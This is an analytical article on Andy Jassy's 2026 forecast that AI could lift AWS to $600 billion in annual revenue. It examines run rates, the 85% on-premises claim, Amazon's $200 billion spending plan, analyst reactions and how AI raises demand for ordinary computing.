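# Andy Jassy's forecast that AI could take AWS to $600 billion a year

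## AWS, the measures of its growth, and the earlier $300 billion expectation

In March 2026 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told employees that artificial intelligence gave Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, a chance of reaching at least $600 billion in annual revenue in about ten years. That was twice what he had previously expected. In results published in October (Amazon, 2026), Jassy said the company may have two businesses with $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. *Andy Jassy’s prediction* (Bishop, 2026) identified them as AWS and Amazon's stores.

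### What AWS sells and who buys it

AWS rents out computing capacity over the internet. A company that needs to run a website or a payroll system can buy servers, keep them in its own building and hire people to look after them, which the industry calls an "on-premises" system. Or it can rent capacity from AWS and pay for what it uses. Jassy led AWS for many years from its launch in 2006, before he took over all of Amazon.

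AWS sold first to startups. Lyft and Airbnb were early customers, and Zoom relied on AWS to handle a sudden flood of users during the pandemic, according to SiliconANGLE's *How Amazon’s cloud chief aims to reset the competitive landscape*, an interview with Jassy from late 2020. By then he was pursuing large companies and governments. In its results for the end of 2025, Amazon (2026) listed new agreements with customers including Visa, BlackRock, the U.S. Air Force and OpenAI. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are AI labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. They are unusual customers because they rent computing on an enormous scale and AWS also sells access to their models.

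Amazon divides what AWS sells into core services and AI. Core services are the older ones, which provide ordinary computing, storage and databases. The best known is Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, which rents out servers. On the AI side, customers can rent AI accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium. These chips are built for training, which creates an AI model, or for inference, which runs a trained model to produce answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Trainium. Customers who don't want to build a model can use Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from many developers and charges for their use.

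### How Amazon measures the business

Jassy usually describes the size of AWS by its run rate, the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. AWS took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its run rate was $184 billion. A growing business's run rate is always higher than its sales in any year so far. At the end of 2025, AWS's run rate was about $142 billion, while its sales for the year were $128.7 billion. Comparing forecasts therefore depends on knowing which measure a speaker means, and Jassy often uses the two without distinguishing between them.

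AWS earned $45.6 billion in operating income on those 2025 sales. Its operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, was 35%. AWS brought in 18% of Amazon's revenue that year and 57% of its operating income.

Capital expenditure is cash spent on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, power equipment, chips and servers. Amazon's headline figure covers the whole company, including warehouses and satellites. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after purchases of property and equipment, and Amazon reports it for the past twelve months. In 2025, operations produced $139.5 billion in cash. Amazon spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment and got $3.5 billion back through sales and incentives, which left free cash flow of $11.2 billion, down from $38.2 billion the year before.

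Operating income rose over the same twelve months, from $68.6 billion to $80.0 billion. Depreciation accounts for much of the gap between income and cash flow. If a company buys a $50,000 server and expects it to last five years, it pays the full amount at once but records an expense of only $10,000 a year. Amazon's depreciation and amortization, which also covers video content and leased assets, came to $65.8 billion in 2025, half of what the company spent on new property and equipment. Much of the remaining cost will reduce profits in later years.

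Backlog is revenue that customers have committed to by contract but AWS has not yet earned. Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* reported that it stood at $200 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Because contracts run for years, a large backlog is a poor guide to the next year's revenue.

### Growth, slump and recovery to 2025

AWS sold $128.7 billion of services in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. The table shows its run rate up to that point. Jassy gave the first figure to SiliconANGLE and the second in remarks quoted by Acceleration Economy. The early 2024 figure comes from CRN's *Amazon CEO* (2024), and the mid-2025 figure comes from Del Rey's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS’ standing* (2025). The last two are quarterly sales from Amazon (2025) and the company's next release, multiplied by four.

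| Period | Run rate | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 (interview) | $46 billion | 29% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | $51 billion | 28% |
| First quarter of 2024 | $100 billion | 17% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $123 billion | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $132 billion | 20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $142 billion | 24% |

Between the second and third rows, AWS's growth first sped up and then slowed sharply. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that growth of 37% in the second quarter of 2026 was the fastest in 18 quarters, which places the last comparable pace around the turn of 2022. By February 2023 customers were trying to cut their monthly cloud bills, as Jassy acknowledged on an earnings call covered in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Speaks* (Evans, 2023). A company that owns its servers saves little by switching some of them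 off, but AWS customers pay by use and can trim their bills within weeks, which slows AWS's revenue growth at once. Growth did not return to 20% until the third quarter of 2025.

On July 31, 2025, Amazon reported better results than Wall Street expected, but its shares fell. AWS had grown 18%, while Microsoft had just reported 34% annual growth for its cloud, Azure, and Alphabet 32% for Google Cloud in its latest quarter. In a question to Jassy, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak said Wall Street thought AWS was falling behind in generative AI and losing share to its rivals.

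Jassy had answered such comparisons in 2020, when he told SiliconANGLE that percentages mislead when businesses differ in size, and that AWS was adding $10 billion a year, far more than anyone else. The argument was sound then but weaker by 2025. Del Rey put Azure at around two-thirds of AWS's revenue, and a business of that size growing by 34% adds roughly $20 billion a year, about as much as AWS was adding at 18%. Google Cloud, at less than half of AWS's size, was still adding much less revenue.

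Jassy said AI spending on AWS was "top-heavy", concentrated in a few very large users, while most companies had barely begun to build anything. He expected that as they did, spending would shift from training towards inference, and customers would want to run inference close to the applications and data they already kept in AWS. He also said Trainium offered 30% to 40% better performance for the price than competing chips. When Nowak asked whether growth would pick up in the second half of the year, Jassy would not commit himself. Growth did pick up, to 20% and then 24%, despite the criticism that AWS could not accelerate. But it remained unclear how much of the faster growth came from the wide range of companies Jassy had described and how much from a handful of labs.

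### The $300 billion expectation

Jassy told staff in March 2026 that he had thought "for the last number of years" that AWS could be a business of about $300 billion ten years on, according to Reuters, which reviewed his comments (*Amazon CEO sees AI doubling prior AWS sales projections to $600 billion*, 2026). He did not say when he arrived at that figure or what he assumed.

Taking 2025 as the base and allowing ten years, the growth rate *g* that gets AWS there solves

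128.7 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 300

which gives *g* = 8.8% a year. Jassy spoke of a run rate, and from the $142 billion run rate at the end of 2025 the answer is lower still, at 7.7%.

This growth would be very slow for AWS. In the first quarter of 2024, during the slump, it grew 17%, nearly twice as fast. Going from $128.7 billion to $300 billion in ten years means adding about $17 billion a year on average, and AWS added about $21 billion in 2025 alone. If it kept adding $21 billion every year, it would pass $300 billion in 2034 and reach about $340 billion in 2035.

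Growth slows as businesses get larger, so AWS is unlikely to keep growing 20% a year for a decade. But suppose its growth rate had fallen by two percentage points every year, to 18% in 2026, 16% in 2027 and eventually zero in 2035. Revenue in 2035 would be almost exactly $300 billion. The earlier expectation was therefore consistent with AWS ceasing to grow within ten years.

The $300 billion expectation would have looked bolder at an earlier date. Reaching $300 billion in ten years takes 19% growth a year from the $51 billion run rate of late 2020, but 11.6% from the $100 billion of early 2024. Jassy's phrase "the last number of years" could cover either date. If he kept the same number while AWS more than doubled in size, an ambitious target became a cautious one. Doubling it in March 2026 would then be less impressive, because the original forecast had become low.

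### The claim that 85% of IT spending is still outside the cloud

Jassy's argument for growth without AI is much older than the $300 billion figure. In a 2015 interview that SiliconANGLE later quoted, he said very few companies would own data centers in the future. In July 2026 he told investors that about 85% of the world's spending on information technology was still on-premises, and "that equation is going to flip in the next 10 to 20 years". He repeated the figure and the timeframe in October (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he is right, AWS has yet to reach most of its market.

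Jassy's estimate of the share of spending outside the cloud has changed unevenly over the years. In the late 2020 interview it was 96%, and in 2021 he said that less than 5% of spending was in the cloud. In February 2023 he gave 90% to 95% and, according to the version of Evans's article on Acceleration Economy, expected a shift over the next 10 to 15 years. By April 2024 his estimate was "85 percent or more", and in December of that year he told an interviewer it was 85% to 90%, which he called "insane", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In July and October 2026 it was still about 85%, although AWS's run rate had risen by about 60% since the end of 2024, which would probably have shifted a measured figure a little.

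Gerut, Millward and CRN report these remarks without attributing the figure to anyone. The most likely source is some version of the worldwide total that the research company Gartner publishes every quarter. The 2020 interview paired the 96% with "nearly $4 trillion" of annual IT spending. SiliconANGLE's earlier article, from about 2019, used Gartner's total of $3.8 trillion and put the cloud at 5.6% of it.

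Gartner (2026) put worldwide IT spending at $5,577 billion in 2025. Communications services, meaning phone and internet bills, made up $1,296 billion of that, and devices such as phones and PCs $790 billion. Services came to $1,492 billion and software to $1,271 billion. Data center systems, which are servers and the equipment around them, came to $506 billion. Rented infrastructure, the part of the cloud closest to what AWS sells, came to $222 billion. Fortune (2026) paraphrased Jassy as saying that 85% of IT spending goes on companies' own servers, which is impossible on Gartner's figures because all the world's data center equipment, whoever bought it, was 9% of the total.

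Whether 85% is about right depends on what counts as cloud and what counts as IT, so the table shows several combinations for 2025. The broad cloud figure is a Gartner forecast from November 2024, reproduced by CXO Insight ME. The others come from IDC, a competing research company. Minton (2025), *Worldwide IT Market on Course for Strongest Performance Since 1996*, gives IDC's spending totals. IDC's cloud figure for 2025 is derived from Minonne (2026), *Global Public Cloud Spending to Surpass $1 Trillion in 2026*, which forecast growth of 21% to just over $1 trillion in 2026.

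| Counted as cloud | Counted as IT spending | Share outside the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Rented infrastructure only, $222 billion (Gartner) | Everything, $5,577 billion | 96% |
| All public cloud, $723 billion (Gartner) | Everything, $5,577 billion | 87% |
| All public cloud, $723 billion (Gartner) | Without devices and telecoms, $3,491 billion | 79% |
| All public cloud, about $826 billion (IDC) | IT including telecoms and business services, almost $7 trillion | 88% |
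| All public cloud, about $826 billion (IDC) | Hardware, software and IT services, $4.25 trillion | 81% |

Jassy's 85% falls inside this range, so it has some basis. But the share is near 85% only when the total includes phone bills and handsets, which nobody can move to AWS. The first row, which uses the narrowest definition of cloud, still puts the share outside the cloud at 96% in 2025, the same figure Jassy gave in 2020. Some of the apparent drop from 96% to 85% may come from a wider definition of cloud rather than from companies moving to it.

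"On-premises" is also the wrong name for the remainder. IDC expected cloud companies and other service providers to spend almost half a trillion dollars on servers, storage and networking in 2025. Gartner's entire category for data center systems was $506 billion. The two companies count differently, but firms like Amazon now seem to account for a very large part of the world's spending on data center equipment. When AWS buys a server for its cloud, the purchase enters the IT total as spending outside the cloud under Jassy's figure, so the faster AWS builds, the larger the on-premises share appears.

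The on-premises share is much lower when measured by physical capacity. Synergy Research Group, an IT research firm, found that on-premises facilities held only 40% of the world's data center capacity in 2023, down from almost 60% five years before, and expected less than 30% by 2027. CRN reported these findings in the same article as Jassy's 85%. This measure is also imperfect, since the giant data centers that have gained share also run their owners' own products, including Amazon's shop. Still, the findings suggest that the shift away from on-premises facilities has largely happened already for computing hardware.

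The cloud's share of Gartner's total rose from SiliconANGLE's 5.6% in about 2019 to the 13% in the second row of the table, a little over one percentage point a year. A literal flip from 15% in the cloud to 85% within Jassy's 10 to 20 years would take between 3.5 and 7 points a year. IDC's forecasts support his timeline better. *Global ICT Spend to Reach $4 Trillion in 2026* (Minonne and Siviero, 2026) uses a narrower count, in which the cloud's $1 trillion is a quarter of all spending, and if both of IDC's projections for 2029 hold, it will be about a third. Going from one quarter to three quarters in 20 years takes 2.5 points a year, and IDC's forecast is slightly faster than that. The 20-year end of Jassy's range is thus defensible on a favorable count, but the 10-year end is hard to defend on any count. Also, over half of IDC's cloud spending is on subscription software, where AWS may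 be paid for the underlying servers while the software company keeps the rest.

The $300 billion expectation, however, never required a flip. If the cloud holds 15% of IT spending today, total spending never grows and AWS keeps its present share of the cloud market, AWS would reach $300 billion when the cloud accounted for 35% of IT spending. If total spending grew by 4% a year, 24% would be enough. Gartner's figure for total spending grew by 10.7% in 2025. Even someone who entirely distrusts the 85% figure can therefore find the old expectation easy to believe.

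Recent spending supports the same conclusion. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on rented infrastructure built for AI would grow 96% in 2026 to $42 billion. That implies about $21 billion in 2025, a tenth of that year's spending on all rented infrastructure. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reported Gartner's October update, which put the total for all rented infrastructure at $292 billion in 2026 and $367 billion in 2027. Without AI infrastructure, the market would grow by about 25% in 2026 and 20% in 2027, well over twice the 8.8% that AWS needed.

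Some of that ordinary growth still comes from AI. In April 2024 Jassy described the move out of companies' own data centers as an opportunity that existed "before you even calculate gen AI". By July 2026 he was telling investors that AI had also boosted core services, because AI agents use ordinary computing when they run software tools, as do the later stages of training a model. This makes a forecast for AWS without AI harder to define now than it was in 2024.

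## February and March 2026: the $200 billion spending plan and the $600 billion forecast

When Amazon reported its fourth-quarter results on February 5, 2026, AWS was growing almost three times as fast as the $300 billion expectation required. Its quarterly revenue rose 24% to $35.6 billion, the fastest growth in 13 quarters. Analysts had expected 21%, according to GeekWire. Jassy told analysts on the earnings call that AWS's run rate was $142 billion, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. But investors were more interested in Amazon's spending plans.

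### The $200 billion plan

Amazon expected capital expenditure of about $200 billion in 2026. That was 52% more than the $131.8 billion it had paid for property and equipment in 2025, or 56% more than the net figure of $128.3 billion. Both 2025 figures cover only cash paid that year, so they exclude equipment Amazon had received but not yet paid for. Unpaid bills for such equipment grew by $10.2 billion in 2025.

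At the end of 2025, Amazon valued all its property and equipment, including warehouses, data centers and servers, at $357.0 billion after depreciation. It planned to spend more than half that amount in 2026 alone. The $200 billion plan also exceeded the $139.5 billion in cash that Amazon's operations had produced in 2025. That cash would have had to grow by 43% in 2026 to cover the plan, after growing by 20% in 2025, though Amazon also had $123.0 billion in cash and securities to draw on.

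Jassy said the $200 billion would go "predominantly" to AWS, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). He said most of the AWS spending was for AI and some was for core services, which were growing faster than Amazon had anticipated. Alphabet had just announced plans to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. GeekWire cautioned that Amazon's total can't be directly compared with its rivals' because it includes the shopping business's warehouses and delivery network. In July, Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion, according to Fortune.

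### Why the shares fell

Amazon's shares had already lost 4.4% in regular trading that Thursday, a bad day for the whole market, according to CommBank's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026). They fell about another 10% that evening after the results came out. On Friday they recovered part of that loss and closed at $210.32, down 5.55% on the day. *Stock Market Today, Feb. 6* (2026) put trading volume at about four times its usual level. Friday's drop was the largest in one day for six months and, with 10.7 billion shares outstanding, took about $133 billion off Amazon's market value.

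Amazon's shares fell on Friday even though the S&P 500 rose by 2%. The Sunday Guardian's *Dow tops 50,000 on chip surge despite Amazon dip* (2026) reported that shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers soared. These companies sell much of what Amazon and its rivals were planning to buy, so investors seem to have believed that the spending would happen but doubted that it would pay off for the buyer.

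Much of the shock came from the size of the plan. Capital Brief's *Amazon shares plunge after showing USD200b capex plan for 2026* put Wall Street's expectation at $144.67 billion, based on data compiled by LSEG, while Bloomberg put it at about $150 billion and CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* at $160 billion. The plan was 25% above the highest of these estimates. Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson said they had expected heavier spending but not on this scale, according to Reuters' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026). They thought Amazon must have seen enough demand to justify the plan, "but the margin of error is shrinking".

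Some investors compared the spending with the dot-com boom, when many of the companies that paid to build much of the modern internet earned only modest returns. Russ Mould, investment director at the broker AJ Bell, said the large cloud companies were turning into businesses that need a great deal of capital, with spending growing far faster than sales. Amazon fit that description in 2025, when its purchases of property and equipment rose by 59% and its sales by 12%. Its free cash flow fell by 71% that year, before it had spent any of the $200 billion.

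Earnings were also slightly below expectations, at $1.95 a share. Amazon forecast operating income of $16.5 billion to $21.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026, while NeoFeed reported that analysts had expected $22.2 billion. AWS's growth had sped up to 24%, but Google Cloud had grown 48% and Microsoft's Azure 39%. Jassy replied, as he had for years, that 24% is harder to achieve on a larger base. NeoFeed judged that the spending plan weighed on the shares most, which is probably right, since the other disappointments were small and AWS had beaten expectations.

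Morningstar left its valuation of Amazon unchanged and called the shares attractive after they fell, though it expected the spending to hold back profit margins for several years.

Jassy told analysts that the plan was not "some sort of quixotic top-line grab", meaning a pursuit of revenue without regard to profit. His main evidence was that AWS was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. He described demand as a barbell, with AI labs at one end and companies using AI for routine jobs such as customer service at the other. The plan depended on the middle, where companies would run AI inside their main products and systems, and Jassy said most of that demand had yet to arrive. GeekWire also quoted him describing AI as an "extraordinarily unusual opportunity to forever change the size of AWS", though he did not yet say what size he had in mind.

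### What Jassy told employees on March 17

Jassy gave a number less than six weeks later, at one of Amazon's regular all-hands meetings. He said he had previously expected about $300 billion, and that because of AI, "AWS has a chance to be at least double that." Reuters reviewed his comments and made them public in a story the same day. An Amazon spokesperson declined to add to them, and Reuters did not report any dispute over its account.

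Employees had evidently been following the share price. Jassy read out a question noting that the $200 billion plan had "received a lot of attention", and began his answer with "that's one way of putting it." He said that AI offered a very unusual chance to build a very large business, that Amazon had "very clear and significant demand signals", and that it was not spending the money just "because we're hoping AI is going to be big". Reuters did not say whether the $600 billion remark was part of this answer, but the remark supported the same argument, because a company that expects to add more than $450 billion in annual revenue has a reason to spend $200 billion in a year.

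Jassy also explained that when AWS grows faster, it has to spend more in the short term on land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear, "a couple of years" before the money comes back. In February he had said that AWS was earning from AI capacity as soon as it installed it. The two statements can both be true if most of the delay comes before installation, while Amazon is buying land, arranging power and putting up buildings. In that case, much of the spending in 2026 would affect revenue only in 2027 or 2028, and the strong sales of early 2026 would be weak evidence that the new plan was wise.

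The market barely reacted. Reuters reported Amazon's shares up about 1% at $213.87 in an early version of its story and up about 1.75% at $215.44 in a later one. Even the higher price was about 3% below the close on February 5, just before Amazon announced the spending plan.

### What the remark commits Amazon to

Jassy's statement was less definite than the usual word for it, "forecast", suggests. He said AWS "has a chance", without saying how large a chance. A 20% chance and an 80% chance would both fit his words, but they would justify very different amounts of spending. "At least double" makes $600 billion the bottom of the range he was describing, with no top, and "call it 10 years from now" makes the date approximate. His statement would therefore be consistent with AWS reaching either $450 billion or $900 billion in 2036.

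Jassy didn't split the forecast between AI and core services. The simplest reading is that his earlier $300 billion figure still stands and AI adds at least as much again. But AI also increases the use of ordinary computing, and he may not have divided the total this way. He also didn't mention profit. At AWS's 2025 operating margin of 35%, $600 billion in revenue would bring in $210 billion in operating income, against $45.6 billion in 2025. At a margin of 20%, it would bring in $120 billion. Investors worried about the cost of AI needed to know which margin was more likely, and they couldn't learn that from a revenue forecast.

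Jassy's remark, made to employees about the next ten years, was also not financial guidance, the formal forecast that a company gives investors. Amazon's February guidance covered one quarter. It gave ranges for the whole company's sales and operating income, along with a long list of risks, but no separate figure for AWS.

Much of this disappeared as the remark spread. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy forecasts cloud revenue to hit $600B by 2036* (2026), leaves out the word "chance". Within a week Parameter (2026), a financial news site, wrote that Jassy had publicly said the company projected $600 billion in annual revenue by 2036. He had spoken privately, about AWS alone, and had not described a company projection.

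### The growth rate behind $600 billion

If revenue starts at *R*₀ and reaches *R*_T after *T* years, the steady yearly growth rate *g* is

*g* = (*R*_T / *R*₀)^(1/*T*) − 1

AWS's 2025 sales were $128.7 billion. Reaching $600 billion, 4.66 times as much, in ten years takes growth of 16.6% a year, which Reuters rounded to "nearly 17%". However, ten years after 2025 is 2035, and the Reuters headline gave the date as 2036. The extra year noticeably lowers the required growth rate, as the table shows.

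| Starting point | $600 billion reached in | Years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 sales, $128.7 billion | 2035 | 10 | 16.6% |
| 2025 sales, $128.7 billion | 2036 | 11 | 15.0% |
| Run rate in late 2025, $142 billion | Late 2035 | 10 | 15.5% |
| Run rate in late 2025, $142 billion | Late 2036 | 11 | 14.0% |

An extra year lowers the required growth rate by about one and a half percentage points. If AWS instead grew by 16.6% a year until 2036, it would reach $700 billion.

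Jassy used the words "run rate" about his earlier expectation, and ten years from the meeting would be March 2036. Reaching a $600 billion run rate by then would take growth of about 15% a year from the run rate at the end of 2025. This calculation is the closest match to what he said, and it requires slightly slower growth than the figure in most of the coverage.

The old expectation required growth of 8.8% a year on the first row's basis. Doubling the ten-year target raises that rate by only about eight points, to 16.6%, because the extra factor of two is spread over ten years of compounding. At 16.6%, AWS would have needed to add $21 billion in 2026, almost exactly what it had added in 2025. The later years would be harder, because in 2035 AWS would have to add $86 billion, two-thirds of everything it sold in 2025.

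Growth doesn't have to be steady. If AWS had grown by 24% in 2026, its pace at the time of the February results, and its growth rate had then fallen by 1.6 percentage points every year, it would still have been growing by just under 10% in 2035, with revenue of about $600 billion that year. As of March 2026, AWS could therefore meet the forecast without speeding up any further, but its growth could slow only very gradually, which is unusual for a business of that size.

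Amazon's total sales in 2025 were $716.9 billion, or $588.2 billion without AWS. At $600 billion a year, AWS would be slightly larger than all of Amazon's stores, advertising and subscriptions were in 2025. It would also be 2.7 times as large as the world's entire 2025 market for rented computing infrastructure, on Gartner's figures. That market would have to become several times larger for AWS to reach $600 billion, because taking customers from Microsoft and Google would not be enough.

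### Inflation and precedents

Nothing in Jassy's remark suggests that he adjusted for inflation, and companies rarely do. With inflation at 2% a year, which is the Federal Reserve's target, $600 billion in 2035 would buy what $492 billion bought in 2025. At 3%, it would buy what $446 billion did. The 16.6% annual growth rate would be 14.4% after inflation in the first case and 13.2% in the second. Inflation therefore makes $600 billion somewhat easier to reach, but most of the growth would still have to be real.

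General inflation is also a poor guide to what AWS charges. Computing has tended to get cheaper over time, and Jassy said in February that the cost of inference had to come down for companies to use AI as widely as they wanted. If the average price of what AWS sells fell by 10% a year, the amount it sold would have to grow by 30% a year to raise revenue by 16.6% a year. By 2035, it would be selling more than 13 times as much as in 2025. Falling prices make a revenue target much harder to reach, although they may well bring in enough new use to make up for the lower prices.

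Amazon is one of the few companies that have grown by at least 16.6% a year for a decade from a starting point like AWS's. Its sales grew 21% a year, from $107.0 billion in 2015 to $716.9 billion in 2025. Apple's sales grew only 13% a year, from $108.2 billion in its 2011 financial year to $365.8 billion in 2021, and Walmart's grew 11% a year, from about $138 billion in the year to January 1999 to about $401 billion ten years later.

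Amazon's record shows that such growth is possible, but it is an imperfect precedent. Amazon's sales total includes AWS, which was small in 2015, and the grocery chain Whole Foods, which Amazon bought in 2017. Amazon also needed less capital for each dollar of sales than AWS does now. AWS was about to account for most of the company's capital expenditure while bringing in less than a fifth of its revenue. Apple and Walmart are among the most successful companies in history, and both grew more slowly than 16.6% a year, so that rate is ambitious for any business that starts at AWS's size.

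### How analysts responded

Most analysts who responded in March nevertheless found the figure easy to accept. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that growth of 17% a year "seems feasible". He argued that companies cannot predict how much computing their AI will need, so they will prefer to rent it and pay for what they use. He added that in five years it would be clear whether AWS was on track. If AWS grew at a steady rate to reach $600 billion in 2035, its revenue in 2030 would be about $278 billion.

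In *Jassy's $600 Billion AWS Outlook Bodes Well for Multiple Holdings*, Versace (2026) compared AI with the early internet, whose use kept growing as people found more things to do with it. He expected Amazon's earnings to rise as it started using its new infrastructure. His portfolio included shares in Amazon and in several companies that supply AI data centers, including Nvidia and Broadcom, so he had a financial interest in the forecast.

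Barclays went further, suggesting that Jassy's figure might prove cautious. According to Parameter's summary, the bank calculated that AWS would need to grow only 11% a year from the bank's 2028 estimate to reach $600 billion by 2036. That implies a 2028 estimate of about $260 billion, twice AWS's 2025 sales. The later growth rate is low because Barclays assumed growth of about 26% a year for the first three years.

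In other forecasts published that month, AWS also grew quickly at first. Citi expected growth of 29% in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *As Demand for AWS’ AI Surges, Citi and JPMorgan Raise Amazon Price* (2026). Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI expected AWS revenue of $163 billion in 2026 and $214 billion in 2027. From there, revenue would need to grow 13.8% a year to reach $600 billion in 2035, or 12.1% a year to reach it in 2036.

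Barclays, Citi and Evercore were all recommending Amazon's shares, so these analysts were not neutral. Their forecasts also assumed the growth that the $200 billion was supposed to produce, so they were not independent evidence that the spending was justified. An analyst could accept the revenue forecasts and still expect little cash soon. Mahaney had named Amazon his top pick among large companies for 2026, yet he expected its capital expenditure to reach about $250 billion by 2027 and its free cash flow to be about negative $10 billion a year, as Parameter reported.

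## April 2026: Amazon's case that AI will bring the revenue

On April 9, 2026, about three weeks after the all-hands meeting, Jassy published his annual letter to Amazon's shareholders. The letter explained where the extra revenue would come from, which his $600 billion remark had not done. Jassy wrote that he had followed the debate over whether AI was over-hyped, whether it was a bubble and whether it would earn good returns. He answered "no, no, and yes", at least for Amazon.

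In the version of his argument that Amazon republished on its website, Jassy says customers were already paying AWS for AI at a rate of more than $15 billion a year. He says they want to run AI close to their applications and data, and AWS holds more of those than any other company. As they use more AI, they also buy more ordinary computing, storage and databases. He argues that Amazon's own chips do AI work more cheaply than Nvidia's, so AWS can charge less and still earn a good margin. He adds that AWS was short of capacity and could not serve all the demand. If Jassy is right on every point, the $15 billion understates both what AI adds to AWS and what customers would buy if AWS had the capacity.

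### Direct AI revenue

In July, Amazon reported that the AI run rate had passed $25 billion. The table compares this figure and the earlier one with the totals for AWS as a whole. The first-quarter total comes from results that Amazon (2026) published in April, and the second-quarter total comes from VectorShift's transcript of the July earnings call.

| 2026 | AWS run rate | AI run rate | AI's share | Everything else |
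|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $150 billion | Over $15 billion | 10% | $135 billion |
| Second quarter | $169 billion | Over $25 billion | 15% | $144 billion |
| Increase | $18 billion | About $10 billion | 54% | $8 billion |

AI was still a small part of AWS in the spring of 2026, but it seems to account for about half of the growth between the two quarters. The 10% and 15% are minimums, because Amazon said only that AI revenue was "over" each figure. The 54% is much less certain because it depends on the difference between two minimums. AI's share of the increase would be 43% if the true AI run rates were $18 billion and $26 billion, and 71% if they were $15 billion and $28 billion. Jassy said "well over" $25 billion later in the July call, which makes the higher numbers a little more likely.

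Thurrott's *Amazon CEO Tries to Explain $200 Billion in AI Spending to Shareholders* objected that the April figure was based on a single quarter, AWS's best ever for AI. The objection was fair, because a run rate of $15 billion means AWS had sold only about $3.75 billion of AI services in those three months. It was weaker by July, after AWS had sold at least $6.25 billion more. Still, AI sales for the half-year were roughly $10 billion, compared with planned spending of $200 billion for the full year, though much of that spending was for capacity that would open later.

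These figures also allow a rough check of the $600 billion forecast. If core services reach the $300 billion that Jassy originally expected for all of AWS, AI would have to supply the other $300 billion. AI revenue would then have to grow twelvefold in ten years from $25 billion in mid-2026, or by 28% a year. That is far slower than its recent growth of about two-thirds in three months, but AWS would have to sustain it for a decade.

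Jassy did not define AI revenue when he gave these numbers, but the letter lists the services he had in mind, including Bedrock, the model-building service SageMaker, Trainium, tools for building agents, and finished products such as the coding agent Kiro. The list does not make clear whether AWS counts the full price or only the part it keeps when a customer runs another developer's model through Bedrock, and the two might differ a great deal. Ordinary servers that a customer rents purely to support its AI seem to count as core, because Jassy gave them as an example of AI increasing core revenue. So the AI figure probably leaves out a good deal of revenue that AWS would lose if the AI boom ended.

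### The comparison with early AWS

Jassy compared AI with the early days of AWS, which had a revenue run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch. Three years into the AI boom, AWS's AI revenue was "nearly 260 times" as large. His arithmetic is correct, and by the second quarter the multiple was above 430.

The comparison shows that customers began spending large sums on AI very quickly. But much of the difference comes from AWS's size and its customers' budgets. Early AWS was a new business inside an online shop, and it sold mainly to startups with little money. By the time it sold AI services, AWS already had tens of billions of dollars in annual sales, data centers around the world and accounts with most large companies. Some of its AI customers were labs that could each spend billions of dollars.

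A fast start is also weak evidence of eventual size. AWS grew about 2,450-fold from that $58 million to its run rate at the end of 2025. If AI revenue grew by the same multiple from $15 billion, it would reach $37 trillion a year, more than six times the world's spending on information technology in 2025. AI revenue must therefore level off at a much smaller multiple, and the comparison doesn't show when.

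The history is more useful as an account of how AWS found its customers. In the full letter, published by Amazon, Jassy recalls that in the startup years, commentators said large companies and governments would never use the cloud for anything important. In 2008, Netflix decided to move all its applications to AWS, and General Electric, Intuit and the CIA followed. Even in 2014, a senior Amazon leader opened a planning meeting by asking why the company was in this business. Jassy argues that people doubted AWS at a similar stage and were wrong. However, AWS is one example, and he chose it knowing that it had succeeded.

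AI would need to spread in the same way, from the labs to ordinary companies' main products and systems. Jassy expects this use to become the largest part of the market, but on the July call he said he didn't know whether it would grow as steeply as the labs' spending had. His uncertainty matters because the $600 billion forecast depends on what happens after the labs' first burst of spending.

### How AI increases the use of core services

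AI accelerators are specialized for doing huge numbers of similar calculations at once. Ordinary servers run on central processing units, or CPUs, which are slower at that work but can run any kind of program. Jassy argues that AI now needs a lot of both, for three main reasons.

The first concerns how developers train models. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers improve it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A model that is learning to program, for example, writes some code. A separate computer runs the code, tests whether it works and returns a score, and the training system adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Developers repeat this a huge number of times. Running and testing the code is ordinary computing, so it happens on CPUs. Jassy said this stage of training takes place mostly on CPUs. That is an overstatement,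 because writing each attempt and adjusting the model still require accelerators, but this stage does use far more ordinary computing than the earlier one.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, also need CPUs. Suppose a company asks an agent why a customer's order is late. The model runs on an accelerator and uses the result of each step to choose the next, but the steps themselves, such as looking up the order in the company's database and then checking the delivery firm's website, run on CPUs. One question can therefore set off dozens of small jobs on ordinary servers.

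Companies using AI also need to store data, including the documents their models draw on and records of what their agents have done. Many use a vector database, which represents each document as a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings have similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the database finds the closest matches and passes them to the model. AWS charges for this storage and search as core services.

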